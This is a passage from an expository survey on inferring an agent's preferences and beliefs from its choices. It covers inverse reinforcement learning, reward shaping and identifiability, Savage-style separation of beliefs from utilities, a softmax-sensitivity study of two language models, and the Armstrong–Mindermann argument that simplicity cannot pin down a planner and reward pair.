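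In the example, V is the same in both rooms under the button hypothesis, so Q is 0.9 higher for the right-hand button. Under the room hypothesis, V is 1 higher in Y than in X, and multiplying by γ gives the same 0.9 difference in Q. With β = 2, the agent presses the right-hand button 86% of the time under either hypothesis.

Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward (1/β) ln π(a | s). An agent with this reward has no reason to care where its actions lead. The same reward fits the policy if γ is 0, so the observer cannot tell from this policy whether the agent plans ahead. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore treats the discount factor as known. It also sets the noise level to 1, since only the product of β and the reward is identifiable.

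Van der Laan and colleagues show that this arbitrary-looking reward is still useful. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the log-probabilities give the correct difference in value between any two policies. They can also be used to predict what the agent would do if it lost some of its options, such as when an online platform removes one. These results hold only if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. In the two-room example, always pressing right is worth 9 more than always pressing left under both the room reward and the button reward. After the wires are swapped, it is still worth 9 more under the button reward but 9 less under the room reward.

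More data from one environment helps the observer identify the set of rewards that could explain the agent's behaviour there, but not which reward in that set is the agent's own. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error excludes differences that the behaviour cannot reveal.

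### Separating the reward from the future

Cao and colleagues show that an observer who knows β can recover the reward, up to an added constant, by watching the agent in two environments. The reward must be the same in both, while the transition probabilities or the discount factor must differ in a suitable way. The table shows how often the two kinds of agent press the right-hand button when β is 2.

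| Situation | Agent that likes the button | Agent that likes room Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, γ = 0.9 | 86% | 86% |
| Wires swapped | 86% | 14% |
| Both buttons lead to X | 86% | 50% |
| Original wiring, γ = 0.5 | 86% | 73% |
| Last press before the task ends | 86% | 50% |

A lower discount factor can represent a higher chance that the task will end after each step. An agent that likes the room then has less to gain from going there, whereas pressing the button gives an immediate reward.

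Some changes of environment do not help with identification. Suppose the right-hand button leads to Y 90% of the time and the left-hand button 40% of the time, and a new environment lowers these figures to 80% and 30%. The right-hand button still adds 50 percentage points to the chance of reaching Y, so neither kind of agent changes its behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

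Two environments that differ enough in principle to identify the reward may be too similar in practice. An agent that likes the room presses the right-hand button 85.8% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and 85.6% of the time with a discount factor of 0.89. The observer would need about 160,000 presses under each discount factor for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred reward.

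The last row of the table concerns a task with a fixed end. If the agent's reward function is the same at every step, its behaviour near the end shows how much it was acting for future reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can use this to identify the reward up to a constant from a single environment. The proof requires that the observer knows what the final state is worth, and that the agent's actions give it enough control over how long it spends in each state.

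Economists more often use an anchor action, an action whose reward the observer knows in every state. In a well-known 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, by the economist John Rust, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. If the anchor's reward is zero, the earlier formula becomes

V(s) = γ × (expected V after the anchor action) − (1/β) ln π(anchor | s).

Everything in this equation except V is known. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, and V then gives the reward for every other action.

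Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true within one environment, where an arbitrary anchor is enough to describe the agent's current behaviour. To predict behaviour in a new environment, however, the observer must set the anchor to the agent's true reward for the anchored action. For example, if the observer of the two rooms sets the reward for the left-hand button to zero in both, the calculation gives V = 9.76 in each room and a reward of 0.9 for the right-hand button, which is the button hypothesis. If the agent actually likes the room, pressing the left-hand button in Y has a reward of 1, and the observer will make the wrong prediction when the wires are swapped.

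Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general anchor: the observer knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This average could come from separate data with recorded rewards. Other methods choose one reward function from those compatible with the agent's behaviour, without claiming that it is the agent's own. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select one by least squares in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, and state that this does not remove the ambiguity. An observer with a prior over rewards could instead average the compatible reward functions to get what is known as the reward centroid.

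The observer could also assume, as Ng and Russell did, that rewards depend only on the state. In the two-room example, a shaping term has the same value for both buttons only if φ(X) = φ(Y), so a noisy policy identifies the reward up to a constant. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, is designed to separate the part of the agent's behaviour that reflects reward from the part that reflects shaping. Kang shows that the method's guarantee requires that rewards depend only on the state, that actions have deterministic results, that the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and that training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. The first fails, for example, when the agent likes pressing the button itself, because its reward then depends on its action as well as the state.

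### Repeated tasks

People bring some of the same aims to many different tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car. The reward for parking is easy to write down, but a car that earns it may still box in its neighbours. They split the reward into a known part R, specific to the task, and an unknown part θ, which covers general principles such as courtesy and stays the same across tasks. In their model, both parts depend only on the state, and the person demonstrating the task maximises the discounted sum of θ + R without error.

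Error-free choices normally don't determine the unit of utility, but here the known rewards do. If a person gives up a task reward of 0.3 to avoid a state but would not give up 0.4, the unknown penalty for that state lies between 0.3 and 0.4 on the same scale. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. Setting θ to zero in one reference state removes this ambiguity.

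Learning is fast if the observer can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the person can either stay in the current state for ever or move permanently to the reference state, where the total reward is zero. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The observer then adjusts R(s) and repeats the task, halving the range for θ(s) each time, just as well-chosen gambles narrowed the range for u(B) earlier. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but only because each demonstration reveals what the person would do in every state.

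The observer may instead have to deal with whatever tasks come up. In this version, a machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than some tolerance ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the remaining candidates for θ, and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

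2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

With d = 10 unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. It holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary chooses. Amin and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d ln(1/ε) for any method.

The machine can make few mistakes without identifying θ. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything else about the person. It makes its next mistake only when a task depends on something it has not learned.

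In an intermediate case, the observer can choose the task rewards but not the environment. The observer can then learn from demonstrations only if the person's actions affect how much time they spend in each state. If every policy leads to the same states equally often, all policies are equally good and the observer learns nothing from a demonstration. Amin and colleagues prove that the more policies differ in how often they lead to each state, the more accurately the observer can identify θ.

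### Known rewards and an unknown attitude to risk

All these methods assume that the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards. If the rewards are sums of money, this makes the agent indifferent to risk. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the observer knows the reward for each step but not the agent's utility function U, which is increasing. The agent maximises the expected value of U(total reward), with no discounting of later rewards.

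With a curved U, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which a person can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. Suppose the gamble pays off 40% of the time and U is the square root of total earnings. For an agent with nothing, the certain €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 4.90, so the agent takes the €50. For an agent with €1,000, the figures are 32.40 and 32.54, so the agent gambles.

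An observer using a standard model would see the agent take different actions in the same state and attribute the difference to noise. The observer could include the reward the agent has earned so far in the state, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli keep this number manageable by rounding the rewards.

This example also shows that shaping can now affect behaviour. Shaping adds a constant to every total from a given start, and here adding €1,000 to every total changes the agent's choice. Such a constant is guaranteed not to matter only if U has constant absolute risk aversion, which includes a straight-line U. For any other U, the zero of the reward can affect choices, although it is arbitrary for an agent that maximises the expected sum. An observer who knew neither the reward nor U therefore could not treat all shaped rewards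 as equivalent. Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of inferring the reward and U together for later work.

Behaviour in one environment is usually compatible with many functions U, and the best policies under these functions can differ entirely once the probabilities or payoffs change. The ambiguity can also do harm in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli, who scale U to run from 0 to the number of steps, construct a case in which a policy is almost optimal under one compatible function but at least 1 worse than the best policy under another. An observer who picked the first function and settled for a nearly optimal policy could therefore serve the agent badly.

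Their earlier result was that behaviour in every possible environment identifies the normalised U. This requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. It also assumes that the observer knows all the agent's optimal policies in each environment, and so can see where the agent is indifferent. Each case of indifference gives an equation between expected utilities, as in Ramsey's method, whereas an ordinary choice gives only an inequality.

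To test the model on people, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, for each state, step and amount earned so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount earned. This is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, although the sample was small and the participants only described what they would do. It is weaker evidence for this model, because people who were aiming for a target sum or answering inconsistently could also give answers that varied with earnings.

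Lazzati and Metelli also propose two algorithms. One checks whether a given U makes the observed behaviour nearly optimal in every environment. The other searches for such a U. It computes the best policy under its current guess and compares the totals that policy reaches with the person's. It raises the utility of totals the person reached more often than the policy did and lowers the utility of the others, while keeping U increasing.

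When run on the participants' answers, the search converged much faster with large adjustments than with small ones, whatever function it started from. Lazzati and Metelli's explanation is that many functions fit behaviour in a single environment, so one is easy to find. In simulations with several environments, fewer functions fitted and the best adjustments could be much smaller.

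## Unknown beliefs and unknown decision procedures

In the examples so far, the observer knew which probabilities the agent was using. The lotteries came with stated probabilities, and the observer of the two rooms knew where each button led. But people usually act on their own estimates of what will happen, so someone who sees only their choices has to infer what they believe as well as what they want.

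### Probability times utility

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if an event E happens and a ticket that pays $15 if it doesn't. If utility rises in proportion to money over such small sums, a bet on E is worth 1.5 times as much to the agent as an equal bet against it. The agent may think that E has a probability of 60% (0.6/0.4 = 1.5). Or it may think that E has a probability of 50% and value money 1.5 times as much if E happens, perhaps because E is a heatwave and it would want the money for a fan.

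The choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. To see why, let u(s, x) be the utility of getting x if the state of the world is s. An option's expected utility is the sum of P(s)u(s, x) over the states, where x is what the option pays in state s. Now take any other probabilities Q that are above zero in the same states as P, and define

v(s, x) = u(s, x) × P(s) / Q(s).

If Q(s)v(s, x) = P(s)u(s, x) for every state s and option x, an agent with beliefs Q and utilities v assigns every option the same expected utility as an agent with beliefs P and utilities u. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives this equivalence for two states. Similarly, when choices are noisy, a larger utility scale can offset a lower sensitivity to utility, because only the product of the two affects the choices.

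Both explanations of the tickets predict the same choices between bets on E. Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that some early theorists therefore saw no real problem, but replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for purposes other than predicting that person's choices. For example, an investor who consults a property expert wants a forecast of house prices, not a prediction of whether the expert will buy a house.

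The difference also matters to someone who has better information than the agent and chooses for them. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of a heatwave at 30%, and a friend must choose for the agent between $20 if there is a heatwave and $10 if there isn't. If money is worth the same to the agent either way, the $10 is better, since 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 20 = 6. But if money is worth 1.5 times as much to the agent in a heatwave, the $20 is better, since 0.3 × 1.5 × 20 = 9.

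### Savage's theorem and its assumption

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about acts that seems to separate beliefs from utilities. An agent whose ranking of acts obeys Savage's axioms ranks them by

Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The probabilities P are unique, and u is unique up to its zero and unit. But in this formula the state affects utility only through the outcome. If utility may also depend directly on the state, P is no longer unique.

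Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility, because they require the same ranking of outcomes in every state. For example, they exclude an agent that prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and the reverse when it doesn't. But they allow an agent that gives an event E a probability of 50% and values all money 1.5 times as much if E happens. This agent ranks bets exactly as if it had state-independent utility and gave E a probability of 60%, so Savage's theorem gives 60% as the agent's probability for E.

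In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work in Savage's framework but allow utility to depend on the event. Their axioms still lead to an expected-utility formula, but its probabilities are not unique, so selecting one set as the agent's beliefs requires a separate economic argument.

Assuming that utility is state-independent may not be enough to identify an agent's probabilities either, because the assumption depends on what counts as the same outcome. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) show in *State-dependent utilities*, first published in 1990, that the same preferences can have two representations with state-independent utility but different probabilities. For example, suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen next year, and an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar only if the rate is 100 and getting a dollar only if it is 150.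 If a dollar has the same utility at both rates, the agent thinks the two rates are equally likely. An observer who keeps accounts in yen sees the agent treat 100 yen at the first rate as equal to 150 yen at the second. If a yen has the same utility at both rates, the agent must give the rate of 100 a probability of 60%.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

Savage knew of the objection from letters he exchanged with the economist Robert Aumann. He admitted that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

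Tsakas adapts an example from those letters. An illness has paralysed a man, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they could then enjoy it together. If it is worth three times as much, a bet on his recovery is worth (0.1 × 3)/0.9, or one third, as much to her as an equal bet against it. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would conclude that she gives him a 25% chance.

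Schervish and colleagues prove that an observer can find a unique state-dependent utility by asking about hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, the wife might imagine that a coin flip decides whether her husband recovers, and say whether she would rather receive $100 if he recovers or $100 if he doesn't. Each outcome has a probability of 50%, so her answer shows in which case money is worth more to her. However, nobody can actually offer her this choice.

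Tsakas instead uses real bets about something else. Suppose doctors enter the husband in a drug trial without his knowledge, and the wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so money is worth the same to her either way. The observer can therefore use bets that apply only if he recovers to find out how likely she thinks it is, in that case, that he took the placebo. Similar bets work for the case in which he doesn't recover. By Bayes' rule, her answers should be 25% and 56.25%. If q is the probability of recovery during the trial, then

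0.25q + 0.5625(1 − q) = 0.5,

because the overall chance of the placebo is 50%. This gives q = 0.2. The probability that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo. That is her original belief, since a placebo he doesn't know about makes no difference. Her earlier bets then show that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers.

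Tsakas suggests that, instead of using a drug trial, the observer could tell the wife that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. The wife must think that the trial or the prediction bears on his recovery. If she thought the drug was useless, both conditional probabilities would be 50% and the equation would hold for any q. The method also assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas describes a way to correct for departures from it. The observer still has to assume that money has the same value in different circumstances, but can look for circumstances in which this is plausible.

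### Sensitivity without beliefs or utilities

Even if utility is state-independent, a realistic number of choices may be too few to distinguish the agent's utilities from its beliefs. Helzner studies this problem for an agent that follows the softmax choice rule. Each option is described by several numbers, which the agent's belief weights convert into outcome probabilities. These probabilities and the outcomes' utilities determine the option's expected utility. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and the observer uses Bayesian inference to estimate the belief weights, the utilities in between and the sensitivity β.

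In simulations with three outcomes, the observer could estimate the sensitivity fairly well, and the 90% interval contained the true value in 45 of 50 runs. But the choices provided little information about beliefs or utilities. Suppose the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If an option has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes, and the middle outcome has a utility of 0.4, the option's expected utility is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the middle outcome has a utility of 0.6. The agent's choices depend only on expected utilities, so a change in beliefs can largely offset a change in utilities.

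The expected utilities of gambles with stated probabilities don't depend on the agent's beliefs, and Helzner proves that choices between sufficiently varied gambles of this kind identify both the utilities and the sensitivity. But the gambles helped very little when Helzner simulated 100 agents and compared 50 choices under uncertainty with 25 choices under uncertainty plus 25 between gambles. They narrowed the intervals for the utilities by 0.8% and left the typical error about the same. They didn't detectably improve the estimates of sensitivity, whereas increasing the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 reduced the error in sensitivity by 27%.

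The simulated agents typically had a sensitivity of around 1, at which an agent chooses the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time, so 25 choices contain little information. Helzner also did not select the gambles to be informative, so other gambles might do better. One suggestion for future work is to offer the middle outcome against a coin flip between the best and the worst, much as Ramsey's method does.

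Helzner then applied the model, without the extra gambles, to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task they chose between insurance claims, and the outcome was how many of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. In the other they chose between gambles that paid from $0 to $3 depending on a draw from an urn, whose contents were sometimes uncertain. Each language model made 300 choices per task at each of five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. The table shows the estimated change in sensitivity per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals.

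| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) |
| Urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance claims, the experiment could reliably detect only slopes steeper than about 36, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

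These estimates do not show what either language model believed. The insurance task had 64 free belief weights and the urn task had 96, but 30 options give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, so no number of choices could have identified the weights. The estimates also do not show whether the language models disliked unknown odds. An agent that dislikes unknown odds could appear to have pessimistic beliefs or to choose more randomly, and Helzner's model cannot distinguish between these explanations. The estimated sensitivity describes the whole procedure, in which the language model wrote an assessment of each item before choosing between them, so temperature could have affected the assessments or the choices.

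### Inferring beliefs from known goals

In longer tasks, wrong beliefs can make an agent appear to want the opposite of what it wants. In the two-room example, an agent that always presses the right-hand button may want to be in Y, or it may want to be in X and be mistaken about which button leads there. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's beliefs would have nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where the buttons lead, and the discount factor. The agent's policy provides only two numbers, the probability of pressing the right-hand button in each room.

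When economists and machine-learning researchers don't know an agent's beliefs, they often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in their review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the probabilities, implicitly make the same assumption.

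If the observer knows the rewards instead, the agent's behaviour can reveal its beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis that Rust co-wrote. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They could then infer from where players served how the players thought each serve direction affected their chance of winning. The inference also required assumptions about the mathematical form of those beliefs. The researchers concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

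A player with accurate beliefs might also serve badly because the best strategy is too hard to work out. Rawat and Rust note that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, beats every human player, so people evidently don't optimise perfectly even when the goal is clear. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of such imperfect agents, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

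### Any goal can explain any behaviour

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show that what an observer infers about the student's preferences depends on the observer's model of the student's mistakes. People often underestimate how long tasks take, and an observer who knows this can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

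An observer can try to infer an agent's mistakes along with its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's preferences, its false beliefs and its tendency to overvalue immediate rewards from the same actions. Several combinations of these often explain the same few actions, and the method can only find biases that the observer has included in the model.

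Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who assumes nothing about the agent's biases. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for each reward function, unlike a biased one. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and looks for pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce it.

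Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner could ignore its input and always return the observed policy. The following pairs all explain an agent that always presses the right-hand button:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for each step in room Y | Maximises the discounted sum of rewards |
| −1 for each step in room Y | Minimises the discounted sum of rewards |
| 1 for pressing the right-hand button | Maximises the immediate reward |
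| −1 for pressing the right-hand button | Minimises the immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Always presses the right-hand button |

The second row shows an anti-rational pair. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R explain a policy, then so do −R and the planner that negates its reward function before applying p, because the two minus signs cancel.

Ambiguities such as potential shaping disappear if the observer sees an error-free or softmax agent in enough different environments, but watching the agent in more environments does not remove this one. An agent that changes buttons after someone swaps the wires may like Y and pursue it well, or it may hate Y and do everything it can to end up there. The other pairs in the table can also be adjusted to fit this behavior. For instance, the last planner could press the right-hand button under the original wiring and the left-hand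 button after the swap.

The uncertainty can also lead a helper acting for the agent to serve the agent badly. For an agent that starts in Y, the best and worst totals under the room reward were 10 and 1. If the helper follows a policy worth V, it falls short of the best by 10 − V. If the agent's reward is instead the negative of the room reward, the best possible total is −1 and the helper gets −V, so it falls short by V − 1. The two shortfalls add up to 9, so at least one of them is 4.5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, it loses at least half as much under some reward function as the worst possible policy could lose.

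### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Perhaps an observer could rule out the strange pairs in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given a planner and a reward function, a short extra piece of code applies one to the other and produces the policy. No pair that explains the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
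2. Given the policy, a short extra piece of code produces a planner that always returns it, together with a reward of 0. Similar code produces a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that maximises the immediate reward. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that explains the policy can be.
3. Reversing the signs also takes little code, so the anti-rational version of any pair is about as simple as the original.

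Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than a degenerate one. It must specify how biased the person is in every situation, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. The policy doesn't determine these biases, since people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even one person's view changes between occasions. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, so if a reasonable pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, it is about 10³⁰ times less probable.

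This part of the argument is a conjecture. If a person's brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might be one that writes down both and applies the planner to the reward function. The right pair, its anti-rational version and the degenerate pairs would then all be about equally simple, so simplicity would not single out the right pair.

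The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the right pair could have the shortest possible program and every other pair an extremely long one. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit their result to languages that need only short programs for basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest reward. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. A language that strongly favoured the right pair over its anti-rational version would need a long program to reverse two signs, and its designer would already have to have some idea of what people want.

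Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Penalising only complex reward functions favours a reward of 0, and penalising only complex planners favours the planner that maximises the immediate reward.

### Learning how someone decides

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what people want or what counts as deciding well, and that observation alone cannot justify these assumptions, which they call normative. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. For example, the students who inferred strangers' tastes from their choices of sweets assumed that people tend to choose what they like.

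Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions of this kind. The first was that the observer knows the person's goals in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the person plans, which extends the idea of measuring β on choices with known stakes. The second was that the person plans almost optimally. In both cases, they also assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators moving around a grid with rewards on some of the squares. There were six kinds, each with a noisy version: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, underconfident about this, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, one of which could foresee that it would do so. They used a neural network to represent the planner and inferred the rewards from the demonstrations. They then measured how much of the maximum reward a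 machine would earn by acting optimally on the inferred rewards. They also tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls of the grid had moved.

| Method | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes a softmax planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
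| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network that adapts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network with a random start predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since accurate predictions don't require the right reward function. The exact planner inferred the best rewards for the same demonstrator but made the worst predictions. Many positions had several equally good moves, which made high accuracy difficult for every method.

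Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. For a demonstrator that was optimal apart from noise, the exact planner led to 9% of the maximum reward, compared with 91% for the network trained on known goals. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, both networks that learned biases from a sensible starting point did better than the exact planner.

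These results come from simulations with 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-goal method was given the goals for 7,000 of them. People would provide far fewer demonstrations. They may also plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge and as the grid study that calibrated β suggests.

Modelling people's biases correctly may still be worthwhile. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that an observer who wrongly assumes softmax choice can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour and keeps the prior. But if the observer models a biased person correctly, that person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour, because it varies more with the reward. Shah and colleagues' results fit this. Their network trained on known goals led to 86.9% of the maximum reward when it learned from the optimal demonstrator, and 98.8% when it learned from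 a noisy one that overvalued immediate rewards but planned around this.

An observer can avoid committing to a model of the agent's biases by assuming only a limit on how much reward the agent loses because of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the idea of a feasible set to demonstrators who are not optimal. In the two-room example, suppose rewards depend only on the room and lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always presses the right-hand button loses 9 × (R(X) − R(Y)) if X is the better room. If the observer assumes that the agent's policy falls short of the best by at most 0.9, then R(X) can exceed R(Y) by at most 0.1. If the policy could fall short by 9, the observer learns nothing. The limit also requires a fixed scale for rewards, here 0 to 1, because otherwise any reward function could be scaled down until it met the limit.

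The observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below one half. These two programs suggest opposite goals, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. With a human Alice, the observer would have to find the corresponding quantity in her brain.

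## Prior probabilities over utility functions

Even after settling on a model of how the agent chooses, the observer is usually left with a range of possible preferences. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer must assign each of these a probability before seeing the agent's choices. An observer who knows nothing about the agent may want to treat all the possibilities alike, but there are many ways to do this, and they give different answers.

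### Flat in which coordinates

If the observer assigns probabilities to preference relations, it doesn't matter which utility function represents each one. The hypothesis that the week in the mountains (B) lies 30% of the way from the week at home (C) to the week by the sea (A) has the same probability whether the observer measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10.

The problem arises when the observer spreads probability evenly over a continuous range. Suppose the observer knows only that B's utility is at least a tenth of the way from C's to A's. If u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, u(B) can be anything from 0.1 to 1. The agent prefers B to a coin flip between A and C if u(B) is above 0.5. If all values from 0.1 to 1 are equally likely, the probability of this is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

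Suppose the observer sets C at 0 and B at 1 instead. Given the same knowledge, u(A) can be anything from 1 to 10, and the agent prefers B to the coin flip if u(A) is below 2. If all values from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the probability that the agent prefers B is only 1/9, or about 0.11.

The two scales are related by u(B) = 1/u(A). A flat density of 1/9 for u(A) becomes a density of 1/(9x²) at u(B) = x, which is a hundred times higher at 0.1 than at 1. An observer who converts the density this way gets the same answer on both scales, but the prior is flat on only one of them.

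The table shows how likely the agent is to prefer B to the coin flip under three priors, and what happens to that probability if the observer lowers the limit on B from a tenth of the way to a hundredth of the way.

| Prior | B at least 1/10 of the way | B at least 1/100 of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in u(B), with A at 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Flat in u(A), with B at 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Flat in the logarithm of either | 0.30 | 0.15 |

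The logarithmic prior has the advantage of being flat on both scales. But it is not flat in the logarithm of the gap between B and A, and the observer has no obvious reason to care more about one gap than the other.

The choice of coordinates also matters to an observer who wants a single answer and picks the function with the highest probability density. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier methods of inferring rewards amount to this. The prior that is flat in u(A) has no peak, but when the observer converts it to u(B), the density peaks at 0.1, so the "most probable" agent barely prefers the mountains to staying at home.

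### Learning the prior from other people

An observer with data on similar agents has less need to guess the prior. The method that Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit developed for decision trees took a prior as given, and two earlier papers show how one might be obtained. Both use interviews with women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco who were deciding whether to have the fetus tested for Down's syndrome. The available tests carried a risk of miscarriage. Each outcome combined the test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew and whether she could conceive again. Interviewers covered only about ten outcomes an hour, so there was good reason to ask new patients fewer questions.

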